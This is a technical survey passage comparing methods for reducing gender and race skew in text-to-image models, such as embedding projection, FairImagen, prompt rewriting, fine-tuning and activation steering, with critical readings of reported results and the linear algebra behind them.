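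Twenty occupations are few for an effect of this size. The gender discrepancy varied between occupations with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so if the two sets of images were independent, the reduction of 0.058 would have a standard error of 0.08. Reusing the seeds makes the comparison more precise, but the size of the improvement depends on the change within each occupation, which the averages don't show. The 80 fitted occupations are better evidence that the effect is real. Their gender discrepancy fell from 0.472 to 0.395, a drop of about twice the standard error calculated in the same way.

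*LightFair* re-tested the matrix on the same model, with the prompt "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person" and similar prompts for other occupations. Gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.43 on its measure, a much larger improvement than Chuang and colleagues reported. But the match between image and prompt also fell, from 29.9 to 28.2 on a CLIP-based score. Chuang and colleagues measured only balance in their generated images, so their results don't show whether their smaller improvement also weakened the match.

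### FairImagen on Stable Diffusion 3

Fu and colleagues tuned FairImagen and its competitors on 20 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with 12 images per prompt. The table gives each method's balance scores, where 1 is an even split. It also gives CLIPScore for fidelity and MUSIQ for image quality, both from the gender test.

| Method | Gender | Race | Age | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
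| Unmodified model | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.165 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.547 | 0.358 | 0.195 | 0.772 | 0.549 |
| Adding a group vector (SDID) | 0.507 | 0.370 | 0.253 | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| PCA on group words | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.782 | 0.567 |
| Asking the model to avoid bias | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.202 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| Naming a group in each prompt | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.210 | 0.766 | 0.586 |

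FairImagen raised the less common gender's share of the people in the images from about 8% to 28%. Fidelity and quality fell slightly in the gender test, and CLIPScore fell further in the age test, from 0.783 to 0.742.

FairImagen's lead over the other embedding methods is less certain. Counterfactual augmentation, which swaps words such as "man" and "woman" to create extra examples, scored only 0.013 lower for gender. Across ten random seeds, the gender score had a standard deviation of 0.024 for FairImagen and 0.016 for counterfactual augmentation, so their order could easily reverse in another run. Its leads over SDID for race (0.019) and over PCA for age (0.009) are also small.

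Naming a group in each prompt balanced gender and race best. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound rather than a competing method, because someone has to design a prompt for each image. That objection is fair for complicated prompts, but a short program can insert "male" or "female" into "a photo of a nurse".

The score of 0.210 for naming age groups is suspiciously low. The prompts named young, middle-aged and elderly people equally often, so a score this low means that at least 53% of the faces received a different age label from the one in the prompt. For gender, the equivalent minimum is 13%. Either Stable Diffusion 3 largely failed to generate the ages named in the prompts, or DeepFace, the automatic classifier, misclassified them. If DeepFace misclassified them, the age scores of all the methods are doubtful, including FairImagen's 0.412.

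### The calibrated projection on newer models

*Embedding Arithmetic*, which proposes a rival method, adapted Chuang and colleagues' matrix for steering and re-tested it on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The table shows the changes in gender entropy (1 is an even split) and in the coherence of the occupation.

| Occupation | FLUX, entropy | FLUX, coherence | SD 3.5, entropy | SD 3.5, coherence |
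|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 to 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.69 to 0.68 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 to 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.67 to 0.64 |
| Nurse | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.62 to 0.55 |

On FLUX, the less common gender rose from about 1% to 28% of mechanics, but they also became harder to recognise as mechanics. (The paper's text gives their coherence after the edit as 0.55, but its table gives 0.52.) Race entropy rose for every occupation on both models, by between 0.01 and 0.42.

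The rival method's gender vectors did much better on FLUX, with entropies of 0.95 to 1.00 for all four occupations. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 they reached 0.99 for firefighters and mechanics but only 0.39 for flight attendants, so some occupations are hard to balance with either method.

### Re-tests of FairImagen

FairImagen's images were much less balanced in two re-tests than in Fu and colleagues' tests. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 occupations, with six images per prompt and the same scoring formula and classifier. The table shows the results for gender and the time each method added per image.

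| Method | Balance, SD 3 | CLIPScore, SD 3 | MUSIQ, SD 3 | Balance, FLUX | Added time, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.113 | 0.707 | 0.749 | 0.084 | None |
| FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.236 | 3.24 s |
| Weak Guidance (adds a group to the embedding) | 0.300 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.486 | 0.17 s |
| Fair Diffusion (adds instructions) | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.484 | 0.244 | 6.00 s |
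| BiasNeuron (changes weights) | 0.128 | 0.710 | 0.738 | 0.276 | Not measured |
| FairFlow (steers activations) | 0.597 | 0.696 | 0.739 | 0.600 | 0.06 s |

On Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen raised the less common gender's share of images from about 6% to 9%. In Fu and colleagues' test, that share rose from 8% to 28%. For race, the score rose from 0.176 to 0.218. The smaller batches can't explain the difference between the two gender results, because even with six images, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would score about 0.69.

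The added 3.24 seconds probably come from extra work the software does for each prompt, such as encoding it separately, since the matrix multiplication itself can't take that long. A better implementation could speed up or avoid this extra work.

*EquiSteer* ran FairImagen's public code on Stable Diffusion XL. With 28 denoising steps, the average majority share within an occupation was 88%, equivalent to a FairImagen score of 0.24. With EquiSteer's own method, the average was 68% on the same prompts. Pooling all the occupations before counting made FairImagen look much better, with an overall majority of 60%, because opposite skews in different occupations partly cancelled out.

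The comparison doesn't include a result for the unmodified model on these prompts, so it doesn't show whether FairImagen improved the balance. On a different set of eight occupations, the average majority share in unmodified Stable Diffusion XL was also 88%.

The studies may differ partly because of how much noise FairImagen added. The run on Stable Diffusion XL used a noise strength of 0.2, which FairImagen's default tuning procedure selected, but Fu and colleagues got better balance with more noise. If the random group component produces most of the balance, a run with so little noise would lose most of the benefit.

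All of these re-tests come from researchers who were promoting a competing method and had little incentive to find the best settings for projection, while Fu and colleagues had the opposite incentive. A neutral test would need to report the noise strength and compare each method at several settings.

### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest alternative is to pick a group at random for each image and name it in the prompt. This works on closed services that accept only text, and adding a word takes almost no computation. But the program must recognise when a prompt mentions a person, check that it doesn't already name a group, and put the new word in the right place. That is easy for "a photo of a nurse" but harder for "the night shift at a busy hospital", where several people may appear though the prompt mentions none.

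The results depend heavily on how the method changes the prompt. Adding a general request such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised Fu and colleagues' gender score only to 0.292, while naming a group raised it to 0.732. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which rewrites prompts using a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), reduced its measure of racial skew by 0.140. MinorityPrompt, which optimises prompts to produce less common images, reduced it by only 0.004.

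More elaborate methods can also damage the images or overcorrect. Fair Diffusion, for example, adds instructions about the target group. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, it balanced gender well but lowered the MUSIQ image-quality score from 0.749 to 0.484. In EquiSteer's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair Diffusion raised the share of women among pilots from 15% to 74%, but men still made up only 16% of nurses.

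### Fine-tuning the encoder or generator

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. *LightFair* trains a small add-on to the text encoder in three stages:

1. Generate images for each group in an occupation and average their CLIP embeddings.
2. Train the encoder so that the neutral prompt is equally far from each group's average. Further terms in the loss make image quality similar across groups and keep the prompt close to its original meaning.
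3. When generating an image, use the original encoder for roughly the first quarter of the denoising process and the trained one for the rest, which helps to preserve image quality.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LightFair reduced gender imbalance from 0.73 to 0.30 and race imbalance from 0.54 to 0.18. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reduced gender imbalance to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for Chuang and colleagues' matrix. This advantage is uncertain because each figure varied by about 0.1 between repeated runs. The advantage in fidelity is clearer, since the score for how well images match their prompts rose to 30.8 with LightFair but fell to 28.2 with the matrix.

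Other methods train the generator itself. *HoloFair* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for producing a fairer set of images. Its overall fairness score rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no loss in CLIPScore. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, BiasNeuron, which locates and changes the weights most involved in the skew, hardly improved gender balance on Stable Diffusion 3.

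Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, computing time and usually a new training run for each model. Changing the target may require another run, and an operator who offers several targets may have to store several versions of the model. After training, though, generating an image takes about as long as before. Unlike projection, fine-tuning can also change what the generator produces from a neutral embedding.

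### Editing cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the model's weights with a formula instead of a training run. It adjusts the layers that pass information from the token vectors to the image, so that chosen concepts such as "doctor" produce different images. Like projection, it is quick to compute and doesn't slow image generation. But it alters the model for every user, and the operator must decide in advance which concepts to edit.

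UCE did poorly in competitors' tests. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, *LightFair* found that gender imbalance rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90, while race imbalance fell from 0.63 to 0.50. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *EquiSteer* found that gender balance barely changed and CLIP-based prompt match fell from 26.4 to 18.1. A drop that large suggests the edit damaged the model or the settings were wrong, so this result may not be typical of UCE. UCE also needs adapting for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which process text and image together instead of in separate cross-attention layers.

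### Steering the image during denoising

Steering methods change the generator's activations, the values it computes while making an image. *EquiSteer* builds its gender vectors from 126 pairs of contrasting prompts, with a separate vector for each cross-attention layer and denoising step. It removes the existing group signal, then adds the target group's signal at the strength typical of prompts that name that group.

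On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the share of men among nurses from 0.7% to 43%. CLIP-based prompt match and image quality hardly changed.

EquiSteer's ablation also helps show what projection contributes when a method adds random groups. Across eight occupations, the average distance from a 50% share was 0.403 in the unmodified model. Adding a group reduced this to 0.165, and projecting out the existing signal first reduced it to 0.095. Leaving some prompts unedited as a further step reduced it to 0.051. This suggests that projection and random groups work better together, although EquiSteer projects activations inside the generator, not the prompt embedding.

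Chen and colleagues designed FairFlow for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. To find the most influential layers, they generated images from two prompts that differed only in the named group, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first, and measured how much closer the first image became to the second. They then trained steering vectors for the few layers with the largest effect. The training is essential, because subtracting one group's activations from the other's gave a gender score of only 0.090 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 0.597 for the trained vectors.

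Another approach keeps the generator's layers unchanged and adjusts the prompt embedding while the image forms. The method of Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, is called Text Embedding Steering (TES). At selected denoising steps, it does the following:

1. Estimate what the finished picture would look like.
2. Use CLIP to compare this estimate with descriptions of the target group and the opposite group.
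3. Calculate how to change the prompt embedding so that the picture moves towards the target group but still matches the original prompt.
4. Apply the change and continue denoising, repeating the process at later steps.

In tests on six occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1, TES reduced gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26. Unlike a fixed projection, it can adjust to the image being generated. But it needs more computation for every image, because each update has to decode a picture and trace the effect of the embedding back through CLIP, the image decoder and the generator.

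Steering methods are generally harder to install than projection. They need access to the generator while it runs, and someone has to calibrate them for each model and each set of groups. EquiSteer also slows generation slightly. FairFlow added only 0.06 seconds per image once its vectors were trained.

The methods also differ in when they intervene. FairFlow acts only during roughly the first 30% of denoising, when demographic features are expected to form, while LightFair leaves most of that period unedited on the assumption that gender emerges later. The two used different models, which may explain the difference. Projection normally acts at every step, so testing it over shorter periods could show whether a briefer edit would preserve more of the image.

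### When to choose projection

Projection suits an operator who runs an open model, can change its embeddings, and wants to reduce skew without training or modifying the generator. The operator can apply a single matrix to many prompts without first identifying the person in each one, and can turn projection off at any time. It is a reasonable choice when partial improvement is enough, or as a first step before adding a random group to each embedding.

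Naming a group in the prompt is a better choice for simple descriptions of one person, and it is the only one of these options available to users of closed services. Steering is worth considering for operators who can modify the generator's software and need close to an even split, especially for heavily skewed occupations such as nursing. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that serves one model to many users, because the training is done once and each image then takes little or no extra computation.

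Results vary so much between models that anyone considering projection should compare it, on their own prompts, with the unmodified model and with adding a group name to the prompt. If naming groups works well, projection may not be worth the extra effort.

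## How are several attributes removed at once?

An operator who balances gender may also want to balance race, but balancing one attribute can skew another. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, found that making images of athletes more ethnically diverse could make them less diverse by gender, because the model drew most South Asian athletes as men. They also balanced eight attributes separately in Stable Diffusion 1.4, across 26 occupations, using a method that adds group information to the prompt. Other attributes became more skewed in over 29% of cases. Some attributes would look more skewed by chance alone, so the large shift for athletes is clearer evidence of a real interaction.

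### Three ways to combine gender and race

A projection can cover gender and race in three ways:

- Stacking puts the gender labels and the race labels side by side in one matrix, so each prompt counts towards one gender and one race. A single projection then equalises the averages of the genders and those of the races. Kleindessner and colleagues use this method to extend fair PCA to several attributes.
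- Sequential projection removes gender first, then removes race from the edited embeddings.
- Combination projection treats every pairing, such as Asian woman, as its own group and equalises the averages of all the pairings. Fu and colleagues chose this for FairImagen.

Making the averages of $G$ groups equal requires removing at most $G-1$ directions. With two genders and three races, stacking therefore removes at most $1+2=3$ directions, while treating the six combinations as separate groups removes at most 5. If the labels are uncentred, as in FairImagen's published formula, both limits rise by one.

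Exact sequential projection removes the same directions as stacking. Suppose the gender difference is (1, 0) and the race difference is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender direction shortens the race difference to (0, 0.8), and removing that direction too eliminates both differences. The program has to estimate the race direction again after the first step, because reusing the original direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves 48% of the race difference.

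*Null It Out* (2020), which introduced iterative null-space projection, also notes that numerical errors can build up when many projection matrices are multiplied together. Its software instead computes a single projection from all the directions found so far.

### What the extra directions remove

The two extra directions in combination projection capture gender differences that vary by race. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding has these average values:

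| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 |
| Asian | −1 | 1 |

Men and women both average 0 on this coordinate, and so do White and Asian people. Stacking therefore does not target it, although anyone who knows a person's race can read their gender from it, while combination projection removes it. If naming a race always moved the embedding by the same vector, regardless of gender, no such coordinate would exist and the two methods would remove the same three directions.

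A model that treats men and women equally, and White and Asian people equally, can still treat Asian women differently from everyone else. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) tests whether removing combinations of attributes helps with this problem. It applies iterative null-space projection to text classifiers and measures how far each group's rate of correct positive predictions differs from the overall rate.

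In hate speech detection on tweets, the average gap was 0.102 before any removal. Removing each attribute's groups reduced it to 0.076, removing combinations of groups reduced it to 0.064, and including every partial combination as well reduced it to 0.054. In distinguishing nurses from surgeons in biographies, the three versions were nearly tied, at 0.087 to 0.090. Removing combinations can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the data.

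### FairImagen's results

Fu and colleagues compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 3. A score of 1 for gender or race means an even split.

| Method | Gender | Race | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.819 | 0.616 |
| Stacked | 0.227 | 0.345 | 0.799 | 0.569 |
| Sequential | 0.106 | 0.345 | 0.771 | 0.525 |
| Combinations | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.601 |

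Combinations did much better on gender, but not on race. Most of the gender scores are multiples of 1/66, which again suggests a test with 11 prompts and 12 images per prompt. If so, the less common gender for each prompt appeared in about 28 of 132 images with combinations, 15 with stacking, 7 with sequential projection and 5 with the unmodified model. The gap between combinations and stacking is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gap in race scores is roughly two images.

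The main test used 100 occupations and only the combination method. The table compares it with other methods that targeted gender and race together.

| Method | Gender | Race | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.785 |
| FairImagen | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 |
| PCA on group words | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.779 |
| Adding a group vector (SDID) | 0.223 | 0.256 | 0.782 |
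| FairQueue | 0.057 | 0.340 | 0.773 |
| Naming groups in each prompt | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 |

When FairImagen targeted both attributes at once, its gender score fell slightly from 0.560 and its race score fell more, from 0.389. Fu and colleagues say that FairImagen beat all comparable methods on balance, but FairQueue, which alters attention during generation, scored higher on race. FairQueue also made gender more skewed than in the unmodified model.

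FairImagen's lead on gender is much larger when race is also a target. Counterfactual augmentation and SDID came close to it when gender was the only target, but both lost much of their gender balance when race was added.

### Does stacking constrain too much?

Fu and colleagues argue that stacking reduces visual detail and fidelity to the prompt because it forces the embedding to be orthogonal to every group direction. The results only partly support this, since stacking produced lower image quality than combinations but a slightly higher CLIPScore (0.799 against 0.792), which measures fidelity to the prompt.

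The explanation also conflicts with the linear algebra. The average for men is a weighted sum of the averages for White men, Asian men and Black men:

$$\mu_{\text{men}}=\sum_r p(r\mid\text{men})\,\mu_{\text{men},r}$$

Here $p(r\mid\text{men})$ is the share of the male prompts that name race $r$. Every other gender or race average is likewise a weighted average of the combination averages. Once a projection has made all six combination averages equal, any weighted averages of them are equal too. Exact combination projection therefore deletes everything that stacking deletes, and usually more. If too many constraints were the problem, combination projection should do worse than stacking.

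The improvement must come from something else. One possible cause is FairImagen's soft penalty, which discourages group directions without forbidding them. If the training set has equally many prompts for each of the six combinations and the penalty uses group averages, it gives gender three times as much weight with combinations as with stacking, and race twice as much. That would fit the larger improvement in gender. But Fu and colleagues' formula uses group sums, which reverses both ratios, even though they describe the rows of their matrix as averages. Tuning may also have produced different settings for each method.

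The added noise is a simpler explanation. With combinations, each draw can push an image towards both a gender and a race, such as "Asian woman". With stacking, the groups are two genders and three races, so if the program draws one of these five for each image, only two fifths of the images get a push towards a gender. If the sequential method adds noise only for the last attribute, race, gender should stay close to its original skew, as it did. The paper doesn't say how the program samples noise for these two methods, so this is a guess. It does report that stronger noise improved balance, especially when the method targeted gender and race together.

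An experiment could separate these explanations:

1. Run all three methods as strict null-space projections, without compression or noise, on the same prompts and starting noise.
2. Repeat the runs with FairImagen's soft penalty, using the same settings for each method.
3. Add identical noise to all three, sampled by combination.

Stacking and sequential projection should give the same images in the first run, apart from rounding errors. If combinations do better only in the second run, the penalty is responsible. If stacking does worse in Fu and colleagues' original set-up but equally well in the third run, the noise is responsible.

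The groups used for removal need not match the groups used for noise. If noise produces the improvement, an operator could remove three directions by stacking and still add noise for a randomly chosen combination of groups to each image. This would delete less of the prompt than combination projection. However, when Fu and colleagues targeted both attributes in images of CEOs, the backgrounds and style became less consistent, which they attribute to stronger noise.

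### How far do the attributes overlap?

If gender and race occupied completely separate directions, removing one would leave the other intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this on CLIP embeddings of face photographs by removing ten directions for one attribute and training linear classifiers for all three attributes.

| Removed | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Age accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
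| Ten gender directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Ten race directions | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| Ten age directions | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing the race directions also removed much of the gender signal, but removing the gender directions did not affect the race signal. Removing ten age directions even hid gender slightly better than removing ten gender directions.

This overlap may come partly from removing too many directions. Removing only five race directions left gender accuracy at 94.7%. The averages of seven race groups differ along at most six directions. Later classifiers rely on whatever still helps predict race, which may be directions that mostly carry other information. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the lower-ranked directions are more entangled with other attributes.

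They also took the 100 coordinates, out of 512, that were most useful for predicting each attribute, and counted how many each pair of attributes shared. Gender and race shared 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. About 20 would be expected by chance, so the overlap between age and race is no evidence that the two are entangled, although Zhao and colleagues describe the overlap among attributes as severe.

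For prompts, *Embedding Arithmetic* tested whether group vectors can be added. It compared the sum of a race vector and a gender vector, such as "black" plus "female", with a vector taken directly from prompts naming both. The cosine similarity was above 0.87 for every combination. Steering FLUX with the summed vector instead of the direct one changed the share of images showing the intended group by less than 3% for most combinations. With 100 images per condition, differences that small could be due to chance.

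This suggests that gender and race combine almost additively. If they do, combination projection would remove little that stacking leaves behind. The cosine similarity doesn't prove this, because content shared by all the groups also raises it.

Even when vectors add well, the operator has to include one for every attribute to be balanced. With gender vectors alone, race entropy (where 1 is an even split) stayed between 0.08 and 0.23 across four occupations in FLUX. Combining race and gender vectors raised race entropy to between 0.79 and 0.93 in FLUX, and to between 0.91 and 0.98 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

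### Small groups and many combinations

Two genders, five races and three age groups multiply to 30 combinations, which differ along at most 29 directions, compared with 7 for stacking. Even 29 directions are less than 4% of an embedding with 768 numbers, so the harder problem is estimating them accurately.

If a training set has 300 prompts spread evenly over the 30 combinations, each gender average uses 150 prompts and each combination average uses only 10. The random error in a combination average is nearly four times as large. Some of the estimated differences between groups will reflect the scenes in those ten prompts, and the projection will remove that scene content along with the group signal. FairImagen would also have only ten example sizes to sample from when it adds noise for that combination.

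Real data may include few examples of a rare combination of attributes, but anyone can write more prompts for it. Using the same scenes for every combination cancels most of the unrelated content, but 20 scenes would require 600 prompts. If the attributes combine almost additively, stacking gives more reliable directions from fewer prompts.

Including overlapping groups can make the problem worse. Subramanian and colleagues labelled tweets by the writer's gender, age, location and race, with two categories for each. This gives 16 full combinations, or 80 groups if partial combinations such as "women in the US" are included. They trained a classifier for each group and removed 80 directions per round, and performance fell sharply after four rounds. Removing only the main direction each round limited the damage. Projecting out the differences between group averages would have removed at most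 15 directions, because each of the 80 averages is a weighted average of those for the 16 full combinations.

Measuring the result also becomes harder. Six White men and six Asian women would get the same gender and race scores as three each of White men, White women, Asian men and Asian women, so FairImagen's separate scores can't show whether all the combinations appear. *KG-FairDiff* does score combinations of race, gender and age, but a batch of 12 images can't include all 30. A reliable test would need several hundred images per prompt, or would have to pool images across prompts. Pooling could hide opposite skews in different occupations.

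## What happens to stated groups and to unrelated content?

A projection matrix that edits "a photo of a nurse" also edits "a photo of a male nurse". If it removed all gender information, the male nurse prompt and "a photo of a female nurse" would produce the same images, and users who asked for a man would often get a woman. A projection aimed at gender could also affect race, age or the scenery.

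### Prompts that name a gender

Projection can make the model ignore a group stated in the prompt. Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *SANER* that Stable Diffusion drew men for "a female doctor" after they applied a projection to CLIP's text embeddings.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, measured the problem on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 100 images for each of 34 occupations from neutral prompts, then repeated the test with prompts that named a gender. Three people checked 500 images from the five gendered prompts with the lowest CLIP scores. The table shows the average share of the majority gender for neutral prompts, converted from the paper's discrepancy scores.

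| Edit | Majority gender, neutral prompts | Correct gender, five gendered prompts | CLIP score, all gendered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Projection | 78% | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 79% | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| Replacing coordinates (Jung and colleagues) | 79% | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 78% | 74.6% | 24.2 |

After projection, the images for these five prompts matched the stated gender only slightly more often than chance. These were the hardest prompts, and even the unmodified model got the gender wrong in a quarter of the images, so the error rate across all occupations was probably lower.

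The CLIP scores suggest that the edits also removed content other than gender. Lian and colleagues' method kept the stated gender almost as often as the unmodified model, but its CLIP score fell by 8.6 points. They attribute the loss of content under plain projection to the use of raw group embeddings, which also removes shared content such as "doctor".

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect on stated gender, using prompts such as "a photo of a man who works as a nurse". With SPD, Stable Diffusion XL's error rate fell from 2.35% to 0.78%, or from about 39 wrong images out of 1,660 to about 13. Chance would not easily explain a drop that large. In CoDi, the rate fell from 5.54% to 2.53%.

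It seems odd that removing gender information could make a model better at following instructions about gender. One possible explanation is that SPD mainly removed the pull of the occupation. In the running example, the midpoint between the genders is 2, and "male nurse" has a gender coordinate of only 2.4 because "nurse" pulls it towards the female side. "Female CEO" has 1.6 for the opposite reason. Suppose an edit subtracts 0.15 times the third number, which represents the workplace, from the first:

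| | Gender coordinate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 2.4 | 3 |
| Nurse | 1.4 | 2 |
| Female nurse | 0.4 | 1 |
| Male CEO | 3.6 | 3 |
| CEO | 2.6 | 2 |
| Female CEO | 1.6 | 1 |

The neutral prompts move to the midpoint, and the two prompts that contradict a stereotype become clearer. SPD could partly work this way if its text directions came from biographies, where gender and occupation are correlated, but Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

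The two studies also report different results for Jung and colleagues' method, which reduced errors to 0.84% in Stable Diffusion XL but increased them on Lian and colleagues' five prompts. The effect on stated groups therefore seems to depend on the method, the generator and the prompts, so anyone who uses a projection should test it with gendered prompts.

### Roles that imply a gender

Some prompts imply a gender without naming one. Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairImagen still produced mostly images of men, whereas naming a group in each prompt added some women. They present FairImagen's result as a strength, saying it preserves a gender preference when the context justifies it but still balances prompts that are less explicitly gendered.

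The method cannot distinguish a justified preference from a stereotype, because it applies the same matrix and added noise to a prompt about a pope as to one about a mechanic. The result shows that the edited embedding can still lead the generator to draw a particular gender, either because some gender information survived or because the embedding still identifies a pope, whom the generator draws as a man by default.

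A weak random group component would produce the same result. In the invented model used earlier for nurses, suppose the generator draws 99% men for a subject after the projection removes the gender signal and the program restores the midpoint. The program then shifts half the images towards men and half towards women.

| Size of the random shift | Women, if the default is 1% women | Women, if the default is 80% women |
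|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 66% |
| 2 | 18% | 53% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% |

At a strength of 1, images of popes stay almost entirely male, but so do images of any occupation with an equally strong male default. A strength that balances the genders in such an occupation would also produce many female popes.

The three prompts also differ in how firmly they imply a man. A king is male by definition, and every officially recognised pope has been a man. Most medieval blacksmiths were men too, but that is the same kind of fact as a modern workforce statistic. Treating male blacksmiths as accurate but male CEOs as biased means matching the workforce for the past and aiming for equal numbers of men and women for the present. That may be reasonable, but a person has to choose those targets because the embedding doesn't determine them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that removing bias from prompts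 with strong historical or cultural ties risks distorting their meaning.

Fu and colleagues cite news coverage of Google's Gemini as a warning about overcorrection. In February 2024, Gemini generated pictures of German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour, and Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Deleting a group direction alone is unlikely to cause this kind of error, because the generator would fall back on its default for such soldiers. The risk comes from adding randomly chosen groups to every prompt, as FairImagen's noise step does, and it grows with the strength of the added component.

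### Editing only neutral prompts

The obvious remedy is to leave the embedding unchanged when a prompt already specifies a group. The program could check for words such as "woman" or "elderly", but it would miss groups implied by names, and "white" in "a doctor in a white coat" could switch off race balancing by mistake. A language model could handle these cases better and could also detect that "the Pope" implies a man, but it would add a step for each prompt.

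The program should check the prompt for each attribute separately. "A female doctor" states a gender but not a race, so the program could skip the gender projection and still apply the race projection. It could skip both for "an empty boardroom", which mentions no people.

Checking the embedding itself is less reliable. A program might treat a prompt as gendered if its gender coordinate is far enough from the midpoint. In the running example, the neutral prompt "CEO" is 0.6 from the midpoint and "male nurse" is 0.4 from it, so any threshold low enough to exempt "male nurse" would also exempt "CEO".

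A single matrix can't debias "nurse" while leaving "male nurse" and "female nurse" unchanged. In the example, "nurse" lies halfway between the two gendered prompts, and a linear edit preserves midpoints, so if the gendered prompts don't move, "nurse" doesn't either. The edit that subtracts the occupation's pull avoids this problem by moving all three prompts together. It would require a reliable estimate of each occupation's pull, which is harder to obtain than a single group direction.

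SANER avoids the limit by using a small neural network in place of a matrix. Hirota and colleagues train it on image captions, such as "A woman is eating salad", as follows:

1. Replace the gendered word to get a neutral caption, "A person is eating salad", and write a male and a female version.
2. Train the network to make the neutral caption's embedding equally similar to the male and female ones.
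3. Penalise any change to the embedding of the original caption, so that stated groups survive.
4. Penalise weaker matches between captions and their pictures, so that other content survives too.

The program then applies the network to every prompt without checking for group words, because the network has learned to treat neutral and gendered text differently. Hirota and colleagues tested SANER on searches for face photographs, using neutral queries about occupations. SANER lowered their index of gender skew from 33.7 to 14.5, whereas projection raised it to 37.4. On a second photo collection, projection lowered the index from 18.7 to 13.6 and SANER lowered it to 9.5. SANER needs a caption dataset and a training run, but it doesn't require retraining CLIP or the image generator.

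Another option is to remove only part of the group component from every prompt. Lian and colleagues first ask a language model for several male and female versions of the prompt and use the differences between them as the group directions. They then scale the embedding to length 1 and split it into a group component of length $a$ and a remainder of length $b$. Their formula keeps a group component of length $\alpha$, chosen so that

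$$\frac{\alpha}{a}=\frac{V(\alpha)}{1-b}$$

Here $V(\alpha)$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the original and the edited embedding, and $1-b$ is its value if the edit removed the whole component. The formula therefore sets the remaining share of the group signal equal to the share of the maximum distortion that the edit causes. The edit keeps about 38% of the component when $a$ is small and about 40% when $a=0.6$.

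This seems to be enough for the generator to recognise a stated gender most of the time. On neutral prompts, partial removal balanced the images as well as full projection did, which fits the view that much of the skew left after projection comes from the generator's defaults. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods remove different directions.

### Can removing one bias strengthen another?

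Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wring Out the Bias* that projecting out one bias generally amplifies others. They define bias as a difference between two cosine similarities. For example, a prompt is biased towards one race group if its embedding is more similar to that group's embedding than to another's.

The argument rests on the length of the vector. Let $c$ be the prompt embedding, $Pc$ the embedding after projection, and $d$ the embedding of a group that the projection does not target. If $d$ is orthogonal to everything the projection removes, then $Pc\cdot d=c\cdot d$. But cosine similarity also divides by the length of the prompt embedding, which has become shorter:

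$$\cos(Pc,d)=\frac{c\cdot d}{\|Pc\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\|c\|}{\|Pc\|}\cos(c,d)$$

Suppose the prompt embedding $c$ has length 5 and the projection removes a component of length 3. The remaining length is $\sqrt{5^2-3^2}=4$, so the cosine similarity between the embedding and any direction orthogonal to the removed component is multiplied by $5/4=1.25$. If two race groups have such directions and the prompt was closer to one than the other by 0.08, the gap becomes 0.10, even though the edit did not target race.

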